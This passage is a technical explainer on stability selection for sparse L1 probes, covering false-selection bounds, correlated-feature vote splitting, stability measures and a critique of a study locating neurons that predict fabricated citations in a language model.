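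Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, for linear regression, this approach can find the right features even when the irrepresentable condition fails. With high probability, it selects no irrelevant features at any $\lambda$ above a certain minimum and finds every feature whose true weight is large enough. A penalty that is too strong may therefore miss relevant features but is unlikely to select irrelevant ones. The proof instead requires that no moderately large group of features is close to linearly dependent. Near-identical neurons can violate this condition too, because any group containing two of them is almost dependent.

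The theorem also doesn't cover the settings that people use. It applies when there are seven or more relevant features, and its proof then needs an $\alpha$ below one seventh and a threshold above 0.99. The recommended values are 0.2 to 0.8 for $\alpha$ and 0.6 to 0.9 for the threshold, and the evidence for them comes from experiments. In the vitamin example, all six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one with $\alpha = 0.2$.

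### The bound on false selections

The better-known theorem limits the number of false selections for any selector, with or without random penalties:

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\tau - 1)\,p}$$

Here $V$ is the number of irrelevant features in the final set, and $E(V)$ is its average over repeated datasets. $p$ is the total number of features, and $q$ is the average number that a fit on half the data selects. If the procedure uses several penalty strengths, $q$ includes every feature selected at any of them. The threshold $\tau$ must exceed one half.

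Meinshausen and Bühlmann's proof starts with a single half-sample, where it uses both of their assumptions. The first is that the selector is no worse than random guessing, so irrelevant features make up no larger a share of its selections than of all $p$ features. The second is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the probabilities of what the fit selects. Together, these assumptions imply that every irrelevant feature has the same chance of selection, which is at most $q/p$.

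Next, we split the data into two disjoint halves and fit the probe on each. The halves are independent, so the probability that both fits select a given irrelevant feature is at most $(q/p)^2$.

A counting argument links selection frequency to this double selection. Suppose that, over many random splits of one dataset, 90% of the half-sample fits select a feature. Each half misses the feature in 10% of the splits, so at least one half misses it in at most 20%, and both select it in at least 80%. In general, both halves select a feature with selection frequency $\hat\pi$ in at least a fraction $2\hat\pi - 1$ of the splits.

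The last step uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches $t$ by $m/t$. For an irrelevant feature, the share of splits in which both halves select it has mean at most $(q/p)^2$, so this share reaches $2\tau - 1$ with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\tau-1)$. Summing these probabilities over at most $p$ irrelevant features gives the bound.

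If each half-sample fit selects 50 of 1,000 features, the bound with $\tau = 0.6$ is $2500/(0.2 \times 1000) = 12.5$ false selections. Raising $\tau$ to 0.9 lowers it to $2500/(0.8 \times 1000)$, or about 3.1.

### How penalty strength enters the bound

The penalty $\lambda$ affects the bound through $q$, because a weaker penalty selects more features. Since $q$ is squared, doubling it quadruples the bound. One can also set a target for the bound, solve for $q$, and choose the penalty to match. Keeping the bound to at most one expected false selection among 1,000 features requires $q$ to be no more than 14 with $\tau = 0.6$ and 28 with $\tau = 0.9$. The simplest way to enforce this limit is to weaken the penalty on each half-sample until $q$ features have entered. With a single fixed penalty, the sum of all selection frequencies estimates $q$.

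The choice of $q$ and $\tau$ can change the result a lot. In the printed discussion, Richardson calculated the bound on the expected number of false selections for the vitamin data. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $q = 57$, the bound was one and only one gene passed. With $\tau = 0.6$ and $q = 3.9$, three genes passed and the bound was only 0.02. Weakening the penalty until a fourth gene passed raised the bound to 3.8.

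With few features, the formula may have no usable solution. In the same discussion, Yen and Yen applied it to the ten measurements in the diabetes data, with a target of two false selections. The required threshold was 1.022, which is unusable because a selection frequency cannot exceed 1.

### Why activations strain the first assumption

Exchangeability is a strong assumption. For normally distributed features, it holds if every irrelevant feature has the same correlation with any given relevant feature and all pairs of irrelevant features are equally correlated with each other. Neurons in a network don't have such uniform correlations. Some irrelevant neurons are near-copies of a relevant one and others are almost uncorrelated with it, so their chances of being falsely selected differ widely.

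M alone can make the bound fail. Suppose that M, Q and R are among 200 features, the other 197 are pure noise, and each half-sample fit stops after selecting three features. With a reasonably large sample, those three are almost always M, Q and R. The bound for $q = 3$ and $\tau = 0.9$ is $9/(0.8 \times 200)$, or about 0.06 false selections, but the procedure falsely selects M almost every time.

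Silent neurons cause a different problem. Suppose we add 9,000 neurons that never fire to the 1,000 features of the earlier example. No fit will select them, so the final set stays the same, but $p$ rises to 10,000 and the bound for $\tau = 0.6$ drops from 12.5 to 1.25. The lower bound isn't valid because the silent neurons aren't exchangeable with the active ones. A whole-model fit on hundreds of thousands of neurons can have a very small bound partly because it counts silent neurons in $p$.

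The bound can hold in practice despite some violation of its assumptions. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested it on two real feature matrices, one of them the vitamin gene data, with artificial outcomes so that they knew which features were relevant. In the gene data, the correlation between a gene and its closest match averaged 0.82. Over 72 settings with 20 runs each, the number of false selections stayed close to or below the intended limit. (They give this limit as 2.5, but their formula yields 4 for the settings they describe.) However, they chose the relevant features at random, whereas the neurons involved in a real task may be the ones that correlate strongly with many others.

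The assumption about guessing is much weaker, but it can also fail. In the discussion, Zhang sketches a counterexample in which every irrelevant feature is partly a blend of the relevant ones, as M is. If there are many such blends and the penalty is strong, the lasso may select them ahead of the relevant features.

### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, drop both assumptions. Their version of the algorithm draws the half-samples in disjoint pairs, so that each random split gives two fits, and they recommend 50 pairs. The larger change is in what they count as an error. Let $\pi_j$ be the probability that a fit on half the data selects feature $j$, and let $L_\theta$ be the set of features for which this probability is at most $\theta$. Then for $\tau$ above one half

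$$E\,|\hat S_\tau \cap L_\theta| \;\le\; \frac{\theta}{2\tau-1}\; E\,|\hat S_{\text{half}} \cap L_\theta|$$

where $\hat S_{\text{half}}$ is the selected set of a single half-sample fit. The left side is the expected number of low-probability features that stability selection keeps, and the right side is a fraction of the number that one fit would select. The proof applies the same Markov argument to each feature with its own probability $\pi_j$, so it doesn't matter whether the features are alike. The result holds even with a single pair.

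Shah and Samworth suggest setting $\theta$ to $q/p$, the average selection probability. For 1,000 features and $q = 50$, this is 0.05. With $\tau = 0.6$ the fraction is $0.05/0.2$, so stability selection keeps on average at most a quarter as many low-probability features as a single fit selects. With $\tau = 0.9$ the fraction is $0.05/0.8$, or one sixteenth. If a single fit selects 32 such features on average, stability selection keeps on average at most 8 with $\tau = 0.6$ and at most 2 with $\tau = 0.9$.

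This theorem limits how many features with a low selection probability are kept, whether or not those features are relevant to the task. M has a selection probability close to 1, so it is outside $L_\theta$, and the theorem does not limit false selections of this kind. Conversely, if 50 near-identical neurons all carry the task signal and each fit selects one of them, each has a selection probability of about 0.02, and keeping any of them counts as an error under the theorem. Adding silent neurons to the data no longer makes the bound invalid, but it lowers $q/p$, so fewer of the active neurons count as low-probability ones.

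Shah and Samworth defend this choice by arguing that stability selection can only be as good as the selector inside it. At best, it keeps the features that the selector reliably finds and discards the rest. With the two older assumptions added, every irrelevant feature is selected with probability at most $q/p$, and the original bound follows.

They also limit the number of high-probability features that the method misses, but only for thresholds below one half, which excludes the thresholds usually used.

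### Tighter bounds

In practice, stability selection often makes far fewer false selections than its bound allows, but it misses relevant features as a result. In the 2010 discussion, Zou simulated 4,000 features and 200 examples, with ten relevant features and a bound of one false selection. The underlying selector, which ranked features by correlation with the outcome, found about 9.5 of the ten when applied to the full data. Stability selection found 5.9 with a threshold of $\tau = 0.6$ and 3.2 with $\tau = 0.9$, and made an average of 0.09 and 0.01 false selections, respectively. The threshold clearly mattered here, although Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe its influence as very small.

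The bound is loose partly because it uses Markov's inequality, which is exact only if the share of double selections is always either zero or exactly $2\tau - 1$. Real distributions don't resemble this. Shah and Samworth derive a smaller bound for distributions with a single peak, and an even smaller one for r-concave distributions, whose tails fall off in a certain regular way. The latter bound has no closed formula.

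They tested the r-concave version with L1-penalised logistic regression on the activity of 1,908 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them cancerous. When they limited the expected number of low-probability selections to 0.5 and set $q = 8$, an average of 1.1 genes were selected under the original bound and 5.1 under the r-concave bound, and the classification error fell from 21.7% to 15.8%. They kept the proportion of cancerous samples the same in every half-sample. This is sensible for probes too, because a small half-sample could otherwise lack one class.

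Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, change the selection rule itself. The original rule uses only a feature's highest selection frequency over all penalty strengths. Theirs averages over the strengths, on a logarithmic scale, after converting each frequency $\hat\pi$ into a score:

$$h_m(\hat\pi) = (2\hat\pi - 1)^m \ \text{ if } \hat\pi \ge 0.5, \qquad h_m(\hat\pi) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

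The method has a quadratic version ($m = 2$) and a cubic version ($m = 3$). A feature whose selection probability rises early and stays high scores higher than one whose probability crosses the threshold at a single penalty strength. The user sets only a target for the number of false selections, and the computation takes no longer than standard stability selection.

With $B$ pairs of half-samples and a cut-off $t$ on the score, the quadratic version's bound at a single penalty strength is

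$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{q^2}{Bp} + \frac{(B-1)\,q^4}{Bp^3}\right)$$

At a single strength, a selection frequency of 0.6 corresponds to a quadratic score of 0.04 and a cubic score of 0.008. This makes it possible to compare the bounds for the same final set. For 1,000 features, $q = 50$ and 50 pairs, they are:

| Bound on expected false selections | $\tau = 0.6$ | $\tau = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
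| Meinshausen and Bühlmann | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Shah and Samworth, single peak (low-probability features) | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Melikechi and Miller, quadratic | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Melikechi and Miller, cubic | 0.17 | 0.003 |

Every row describes the same selected features, so the smaller numbers come entirely from stronger assumptions. For the quadratic version, Melikechi and Miller assume that all four half-samples of two random splits select a given irrelevant feature with probability at most $(q/p)^4$. This would be natural if each split used new data, but the splits reuse the same examples, so a feature that looks good by chance in one split tends to look good in the next. If no feature is relevant and all are equally likely to be selected, the true probability is above $(q/p)^4$ unless the chance that both halves of a split select the feature is the same in every dataset. The assumption can still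 hold when relevant features take up many of the $q$ places, which leaves each irrelevant feature with a selection probability well below the average of $q/p$.

The simulations are still encouraging. Melikechi and Miller ran 24 experiments, a third of them with logistic regression. In nearly all of them, the two new versions came closer to the target number of false selections than the older methods and found more relevant features. One example had 15 relevant features among 200 and a target of one false selection. The older methods found two or three of the 15, the quadratic version found six, and the cubic version found eight. The cubic version made one false selection and the others made none.

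On the colon data, with a target of 0.5, the new versions selected 11 and 16 genes, while the older ones selected 1 to 7. A literature search linked all of the genes to colon cancer. This search is weaker evidence than the simulations because so many genes have some published link to cancer.

### The bootstrap and Bolasso

Stability selection uses half-samples because the proofs require two independent fits, and half is the largest share of the data that leaves room for a second, disjoint sample of the same size. Most resampling in statistics uses the bootstrap, which Shah and Samworth found gives very similar selection frequencies. But a bootstrap sample of $n$ draws contains about 63% of the distinct examples, so two of them overlap heavily and the fits are not independent. The disadvantage of half-samples is that the frequencies describe a probe trained on $n/2$ examples, which finds weak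 features less reliably than one trained on all $n$.

Bach's *Bolasso* (2008) runs the lasso on bootstrap samples, keeps only the features that every run selects, and refits those by ordinary least squares. This amounts to stability selection with a threshold of 1. *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009) explains why it works. If the penalty weakens at the right rate as the sample grows, the lasso selects each relevant feature with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. It selects irrelevant features only some of the time, so with enough runs, each of them will be missing from at least one.

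With a finite sample, requiring every run to agree can discard relevant features. If the runs were independent, a relevant feature that each run selects with 98% probability would be selected in all 50 runs only 36% of the time. The result also depends on choosing the right penalty. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that Bolasso can pick up noise features if the penalty is too strong, whereas their theorem for the randomised lasso rules this out.

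### How correlated features split the vote

Suppose neurons A and B are interchangeable and every fit selects exactly one of them. If 50 of 100 half-sample fits select A and the other 50 select B, both have a selection frequency of 0.5 and fall below a threshold of 0.6. The final set contains neither, although every fit used the signal they share. Kent raised this problem in the 2010 discussion and warned that one might falsely conclude that neither variable is needed.

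In a single dataset, selections are rarely split evenly between the two neurons. By chance, one will have the stronger association with the label in the full sample, and this advantage carries over to the half-samples. The difference in association varies between half-samples, around its full-sample value, about as much as the full-sample value varies around zero across datasets. For large samples, A's selection frequency is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

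| Threshold | A passes | B passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% of datasets | 40% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10% of datasets | 10% | 80% |

A high selection frequency therefore does not prove that a feature has no substitute. In one dataset out of five, one of two equally good neurons passes a threshold of 0.9, and which one passes is a matter of chance. The half-samples all come from the same dataset, so they share its chance patterns, which only new data can reveal. Simulations by Kirk, Lewin and Stumpf in the printed discussion show the same behaviour for two relevant features with a correlation of 0.8. In some datasets one feature had a high selection frequency, in some the other did, and in some neither did.

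Faletto and Bien (2022) prove in *Cluster Stability Selection* that vote-splitting can also put features in the wrong order. In their example, the outcome depends on a strong hidden signal and a somewhat weaker visible feature, and the data contain two slightly noisy copies of the hidden signal. As the sample grows, the lasso selects one copy first and then the weaker feature. If each fit stops after two features, each copy's expected selection frequency tends to 1/2, while the weaker feature's tends to 1. Stability selection thus ranks the weaker feature first, although either copy predicts the outcome better. In their simulation with ten copies, many weak features likewise ranked above all of the copies.

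Their remedy builds on counting related features as a group. Given clusters of correlated features, it records how often a fit selects at least one member of each cluster. A cluster that passes the threshold enters later models as a single feature, for instance an average that gives more weight to the members selected more often. Shah and Samworth's error guarantees apply to these clusters instead of individual features. In the example with two copies, the cluster's expected selection frequency is at least as high as the weaker feature's once the sample is large enough.

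The clusters must be defined first, and if they are poorly chosen, the guarantee is still valid but applies to groups that mean little. Kirk and colleagues suggest using an elastic net inside stability selection instead. In their simulated example, this recovered all members of the correlated groups without defining the groups first. Beinrucker and colleagues (2016), whose work Faletto and Bien summarise, use smaller subsamples and give each fit only a random subset of the features. When a fit includes neuron A but not neuron B, B cannot be selected in place of A.

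## Stability selection applied to neural activations

Stability selection is difficult to apply to neural activations because neurons far outnumber labelled examples, many neurons are silent or nearly identical, and the examples often come in related groups. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues applied the method to all 1,769,472 feed-forward neurons of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to find neurons that predict fake citations. They state that the expected number of false selections is well below one, but they don't report the number needed to check this. Several other studies use procedures that look similar but have no error bound.

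### The fake-citation neurons

Chen and colleagues asked the model for references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and in lists of 5, 10 and 15. This gave about 12,000 references. They looked up each one in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, and labelled its title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) as right or wrong. For doubtful cases, they had GPT-5.4-mini search the web. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels, and their judgements matched in 93% of cases.

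For each field, Chen and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT score over the tokens of that field, so each reference became one row. They then balanced the classes by discarding rows from the larger class. The model got the authors right in only about 1,650 of the 12,000 references, so the balanced dataset for authors has at most about 3,300 rows and 1.77 million columns.

They first fitted an elastic net with an L1 ratio of 0.8 for each field, choosing the penalty strength with a score that increased with validation AUROC and decreased with the share of neurons given non-zero weights. They then repeated the fit on 20 random resamples, each half the size of the dataset, and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. Of these, they kept only neurons with positive weights, whose larger contributions are associated with wrong fields.

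This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. The middle third of the 64 layers contains 60% of the author neurons, and the first third contains 67% of the DOI neurons. Title and year neurons are most common in the last third. The counts do not measure how widely the model spreads each kind of information, because the penalty strength and the number of rows can differ between fields.

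### Checking the bound

Chen and colleagues cite Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on the expected number of false selections and write that, with their threshold and a large $p$, it "remains well below one". With their numbers the bound is

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2 \times 0.6 - 1) \times 1{,}769{,}472} \approx \frac{q^2}{353{,}894}$$

This is below one only if $q$, the average number of neurons that a half-size fit selects, is less than about 595. The paper doesn't report $q$, and the threshold and $p$ alone don't establish the claim.

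Their results imply that $q$ is at least 145.6, because the selection frequencies of all neurons add up to $q$. Each of the 224 title neurons was selected in at least 13 of 20 fits, so each adds at least 0.65 to the sum.

| Field | Neurons kept | Smallest possible $q$ | Bound at that $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 146 | 0.06 |
| Year | 129 | 84 | 0.02 |
| Authors | 78 | 51 | 0.007 |
| Venue | 51 | 33 | 0.003 |
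| DOI | 30 | 20 | 0.001 |

The true $q$ is larger, since it also counts neurons with negative weights and neurons that entered fewer than 13 fits. The BERT study by Blicharz and Grunwald gives a rough idea of how much the less frequent neurons add. Its actual average set was 1.5 to 1.8 times as large as the same minimum calculated from its stable neurons. If that ratio holds for the citation neurons, and as many negative neurons as positive ones passed the threshold, then $q$ for titles would be between about 440 and 520, and the bound between 0.5 and 0.8. The ratio is probably higher for the citation study, because its resamples have less data in common than the BERT fits. So the claim is plausible for the other four fields, but for titles the bound may not be well below one and could exceed it.

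An expected 0.8 false neurons among 224 would still be an excellent result. A more serious concern is that $p$ includes silent neurons, which lower the bound without making the selection more reliable. If only 200,000 of the 1.77 million neurons were active enough to be selected, $q$ would have to stay below 200 instead of 595 for the same bound.

The small number of fits also makes the selection frequencies imprecise. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest about 100 fits. A neuron that would be selected in half of all possible half-samples has a 13% chance of passing the 60% threshold with 20 fits, but only a 2% chance with 100. A neuron that would be selected in 70% of them has a 77% chance of passing with 20 fits and a 98% chance with 100. Some neurons are therefore on the list, and others missing from it, because of chance in the resampling.

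Chen and colleagues also call their resamples "bootstrap" resamples, which usually means drawing with replacement. A half-size sample drawn that way contains about 39% of the distinct rows, but the theorem assumes halves drawn without replacement. The difference is unlikely to change the selection frequencies much, but they should have specified which method they used.

### What shuffled labels can rule out

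As a further check, Chen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with randomly shuffled labels, and no neuron passed the threshold. Shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels but keeps the correlations among neurons. Any neuron that passed would have done so by chance. Unlike the bound, this test doesn't depend on irrelevant neurons being interchangeable, so in principle it is better evidence against chance selections.

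The strength of the evidence depends on the number of reruns, which they don't report. If the procedure selected an average of three false neurons, and these entered independently, a single rerun would still select none about 5% of the time. One empty rerun rules out averages above about three, while 20 empty reruns would rule out averages above 0.15. Correlated neurons tend to enter together, which makes empty reruns more common and weakens the evidence. Vaddi and Vaddi used 20 permutations to test each probe's AUROC, so the smallest p-value they could justify is 1/21, or about 0.048, but they report values of zero.

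The rerun with shuffled labels may also have been too easy to pass. If "the entire procedure" included the search for a penalty strength, the probe could not have predicted shuffled labels much better than chance at any strength. A score that also rewards sparsity would then favour the strongest penalty, under which the probe might select almost no neurons in any fit. The test is informative only if the shuffled fits select about as many neurons as the real ones.

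Even a well-designed shuffled rerun can't detect confounding. According to Chen and colleagues, the share of correct titles ranges from near 0% on some topics to over 90% on others. Suppose, to simplify, that the model gets 90% of titles right on half of the topics and 10% on the other half. A neuron that is active only on the harder topics would predict wrong titles with an AUROC of 0.90, even if its activity didn't differ between right and wrong titles within any topic. It would be selected in the real run but not in the shuffled one, just as a neuron that tracks errors would be.

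Chen and colleagues put each topic entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so a probe cannot score well on the test data by detecting topics from its training data. But a neuron that responds to a whole area, such as machine learning, could still predict well on new topics if the model is more accurate in that area than in others.

A second shuffle, which permutes the labels only within each topic, could reveal such neurons. Every topic keeps its error rate, so neurons that merely track the topic would still pass the threshold, while neurons that separate right from wrong references within a topic would not. Any neuron that passes in both the real run and this one may only be tracking the topic.

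Shuffling the labels also can't show whether other neurons would work too. If neurons A and B carry the same information, shuffling removes both neurons' associations with the label, so a rerun that selects nothing is no evidence against B. Nor can shuffling reveal that the lasso selects the mixed neuron M from the earlier examples because it correlates with two relevant neurons. When the labels are random, no neuron is relevant, so M has no advantage over any other.

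### Procedures that resemble stability selection

Blicharz and Grunwald run 15 fits for each text generator, using three five-part splits of the data, and call a coordinate stable if at least 12 of the fits (80%) select it. For GPT-4's texts, the fits selected 106 coordinates at least once, and 60 of those were stable. This procedure resembles stability selection with a strict threshold, but its training sets overlap much more. Two training sets from the same split share three quarters of their texts, and two from different splits share about four fifths. The proof of the error bound relies on pairs of fits with no data in common, so the bound doesn't apply here, and Blicharz and Grunwald don't claim that it does.

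The 80% threshold is also less demanding than it seems, because the training sets overlap so much. A coordinate's measured association with the label varies only half as much between these training sets as between random half-samples. For a coordinate near the entry threshold, being selected in 80% of the BERT fits is therefore about as hard as being selected in 66% of half-sample fits with the same $\lambda$.

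The resampling scheme affects agreement between fits in the same way. Consider a large group of neurons whose true association with the label is exactly at the entry threshold, so that a new dataset would select each of them with a probability of one half. Let $r$ be the correlation between a neuron's measured associations in two samples. If these associations are normally distributed, the selected sets have a Jaccard similarity of about

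$$J = \frac{\pi/2 + \arcsin r}{3\pi/2 - \arcsin r}$$

| The two fits use | $r$ | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate datasets, or the two disjoint halves of one | 0 | 0.33 |
| Two random half-samples of one dataset | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two full-size bootstrap samples | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A bootstrap sample and the full dataset | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two training sets from one five-part split | 0.75 | 0.63 |
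| Two training sets from different five-part splits | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| The same data with different solver seeds | 1 | 1.00 |

The neurons are equally informative in every row, and only the amount of shared data changes. Real selected sets also contain strong neurons that almost every fit selects, and these neurons raise all of the values except the last.

The BERT study's similarities of 0.67 to 0.76 are not directly comparable with the 0.45 to 0.69 that Cavus and colleagues found for hallucination neurons. The first range comes from overlapping training sets and the second from bootstrap samples, so some of the difference would appear even if both sets of neurons were equally repeatable.

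Vaddi and Vaddi's average of 0.467 across random seeds is even harder to interpret. The averages for their 60 individual probes ranged from 0.351 to 0.640, and they describe no resampling of the data. If the seeds affected only the solver, a value this low suggests that the solver stopped before reaching the optimum. If the seeds also changed the training split, the value reflects sampling variation, but we can't judge it without knowing how much data the splits shared. The value doesn't support their conclusion that the neurons reflect "genuine signal" in either case. Cavus and colleagues' figure for TriviaQA, 0.47, is almost the same but measures something different.

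In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use bootstrap samples to check the stability of their feature selection, but they don't use an L1 probe. They want to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which tends to answer in English. They train a sparse dictionary for each layer and keep the top $K$ latents, scored by how much more active each is in the target language than in English and how much increasing it shifts the model's first words towards that language. They repeat the selection on bootstrap samples, measure how much the resulting lists overlap with the list from the full data, and replace latents whose sign agrees in fewer than 90% of the samples.

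Comparing each resample with the full data gives higher agreement than comparing resamples with each other, as the table shows. A fixed-length list also doesn't protect against noise by itself, because a ranking always has a top $K$, even when the labels are random. The sign check would be a useful addition to stability selection. Chen and colleagues interpret positive weights as a link to errors, so it would help to know how many of the 20 fits gave each neuron a positive weight.

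Saha and colleagues also report a bootstrap stability of 0.91 for their full method. This measures how closely the directions along which they edit the activations match across resamples, computed as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, rather than the share of latents that reappear.

Another kind of stability for latents is whether they reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this. With a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents reappeared at a sparsity setting of $k = 64$, and almost none at $k = 256$. Stability selection keeps the autoencoder fixed, so it can select a latent in every half-sample even if that latent has no counterpart in another autoencoder trained on the same model.

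### Correcting agreement for chance

Two random sets of features overlap slightly by chance, and larger sets overlap more. If each contains $k$ of $p$ features, they share $k^2/p$ features on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about $k/(2p-k)$. For sets of 74 of BERT's 9,216 coordinates, the similarity is about 0.004. Blicharz and Grunwald use such random sets as their baseline and report that agreement between their fits was 150 to 230 times higher.

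This ratio depends heavily on the total number of features. For ten neurons out of 348,160, chance agreement is about 0.000015, so Cavus and colleagues' 0.47 is roughly 30,000 times the baseline. Their ratio is higher because they select from a much larger pool, most of which the probe would never select, and not because their selected sets are more repeatable than the BERT ones. A fairer baseline would draw random sets from features that had a realistic chance of selection. If BERT had 500 such coordinates, two random sets of 74 would have a similarity of 0.08, and the observed agreement for GPT-4's texts would be about ten times that.

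It is better to correct for chance on a fixed scale. Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, listed the properties that a stability measure should have and found that the ordinary Pearson correlation between selected sets has all of them. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, generalised this to a measure based on selection frequencies. For $M$ fits that select $\bar k$ features on average, it is

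$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat\pi_j(1-\hat\pi_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{p}\right)}$$

The numerator is the variance of each feature's selection across fits, averaged over features. It is zero if every fit selects the same features. The denominator is the variance expected if each fit selected its features at random. The measure is one minus this ratio, so it is 1 for identical sets and close to 0 for random ones, whatever their size.

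One cell of the BERT grid shows the advantage of $\hat\Phi$ over Jaccard similarity. With 3,500 of GPT-4's texts and the strongest penalty, the Jaccard similarity was 0.867, although probably only one of the 15 draws selected anything. In that case $\hat\Phi$ would be almost exactly zero, because no two draws selected the same coordinate. If every set is empty, $\hat\Phi$ is undefined because its denominator is zero, which is more sensible than the perfect score Jaccard similarity would give.

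If all sets are the same size, $\hat\Phi$ equals the average share of features that two fits have in common, corrected for chance. A Jaccard similarity of 0.76 then becomes about 0.86, and one of 0.47 becomes about 0.64. Nearly all of this increase comes from dividing the overlap by the set size instead of the size of the union, because the correction for chance is tiny for sets this sparse. The correction matters more when a probe keeps a large part of a small layer. Two sets that each contain an independently chosen random half of the features have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33, but their expected $\hat\Phi$ is zero.

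The measure doesn't correct for shared training data, so it can't make the rows of the earlier table comparable. It also treats near-identical neurons as unrelated, so it falls when different fits select different ones, even if every fit uses the same signal. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) shows that standard measures underestimate stability in such cases, and generalises the 2018 measure so that selecting different but correlated features counts towards stability. One can also cluster the features and compute $\hat\Phi$ for the clusters.

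### A procedure for activation data

The steps below use the citation study's 50 topics as an example, with ten topics set aside for testing.

1. **Resample whole topics or documents, never tokens.** If a title has ten tokens and one splits the tokens at random, both halves will contain part of that title 99.8% of the time, so the two fits are far from independent. Splitting by reference is better but still not enough here. Each topic appeared in 24 prompts, and the model may well have produced the same reference for several of them. In the BERT data, a human text and the AI text generated from it should stay together for the same reason.

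2. **Draw disjoint pairs of halves.** Split the 40 training topics into 20 and 20, fit the probe on each half, and repeat this 50 times. Check that both classes are well represented in every half. Selection frequencies will probably be lower than with a random split of references, because each fit covers only 20 topics. They will also be a better guide to what would happen with new topics.

3. **Balance, scale and filter inside each half.** Filtering by label on the full data is especially harmful. Suppose the labels are random and one keeps the 1,000 neurons out of 1.77 million with the largest gaps between classes. Each of them has a chance association of at least 3.4 standard errors in the full data. In random half-samples, the association will still average at least 2.4 standard errors, in the same direction, so many of these neurons could pass. If the filter runs separately in each half,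 it is simply part of the selector, and $p$ remains the number of neurons before filtering. Removing silent neurons without looking at the labels is safe to do once at the start, and it makes $p$ more realistic.

4. **Fix $q$ before looking at the results.** With 200,000 active neurons and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is one false selection at $q = 400$. With a threshold of 0.6, $q$ would have to be 200. In each half, weaken the penalty until $q$ neurons have entered. The bound still assumes that irrelevant neurons are interchangeable, so treat it as a rough guide.

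5. **Record the frequency and sign of every neuron.** A neuron that passes the threshold but changes sign between fits has no clear interpretation as a neuron for or against errors. Keep the neurons with negative weights in the published results even if a later experiment uses only the positive ones.

6. **Group correlated neurons and count selections per group.** Define the groups from the activations alone, without the labels. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neighbouring index numbers are not a reason to group them. A group in which no neuron passes but some member is selected in nearly every fit is evidence of a signal with several interchangeable carriers.

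7. **Rerun with shuffled labels, using the same $q$.** Shuffle them once across all references to test for chance and once within topics to test for topic effects, and repeat each as often as the computing budget allows. With $q$ fixed, the shuffled fits can't pass the test by selecting nothing.

8. **Publish enough for others to check the result.** This means the number of topics and references, $p$ before and after removing silent neurons, $q$, the threshold, the number of fits, the frequencies (including those just below the threshold) and the groups. Report $\hat\Phi$ between the two halves of each pair as well. Those halves have no topics in common, so it estimates how well two independent studies with 20 topics each would agree.

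## Selecting neurons or sparse-autoencoder latents

The number of features an L1 probe needs depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations. Rotating the coordinates preserves the information, but a probe that needed one non-zero weight may then need hundreds. A sparse autoencoder provides new coordinates, called latents, and is designed so that only a few are active at a time. Many researchers hoped that task information would also be sparse in the latents, but so far probes on them have rarely beaten ordinary logistic regression.

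### The same information in rotated coordinates

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated, standardised coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the outcome of a linear regression is exactly $u_1$. Rotating the axes by an angle $\theta$ gives new coordinates

$$v_1 = u_1\cos\theta - u_2\sin\theta, \qquad v_2 = u_1\sin\theta + u_2\cos\theta$$

These are also uncorrelated and standardised, and the outcome is now $v_1\cos\theta + v_2\sin\theta$. The table shows the two lasso weights for three angles.

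| $\lambda$ | No rotation | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.87, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.40, 0 | 0.27, 0 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.20, 0 | 0.07, 0 | 0, 0 |

After a 45° rotation, a perfect fit needs two weights whose absolute values sum to 1.41, instead of one weight of 1. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the probe selects nothing, although the coordinates still determine the outcome exactly. After a 30° rotation with $\lambda = 0.6$, it selects only $v_1$, which mixes the outcome with the irrelevant $u_2$. An L2 probe makes the same predictions in all three cases, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights.

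An L1 probe penalizes total absolute weight, so it favours directions close to an axis, whether or not the axes mean anything. This preference grows with the number of dimensions. It is strong in BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state, where a weight vector of length 1 has a total absolute weight of 1 if it lies along one axis, about 22 if it points in a random direction, and 27.7 if it is spread evenly over all the axes.

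This bias matters less for feed-forward neurons, because rotating their values before the nonlinearity would change the layer's output. In the residual stream, apart from some details of normalisation, one could rotate the vector, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that produces the same text. An L1 probe would select different coordinates in the two models.

Training may favour some axes, so a small selected set of residual-stream coordinates may be meaningful. To test this, researchers could apply a random rotation to the hidden states and repeat the L1 fit. If the rotated coordinates give equally small sets that predict equally well, the original axes were not special.

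### Latent probes against ordinary logistic regression

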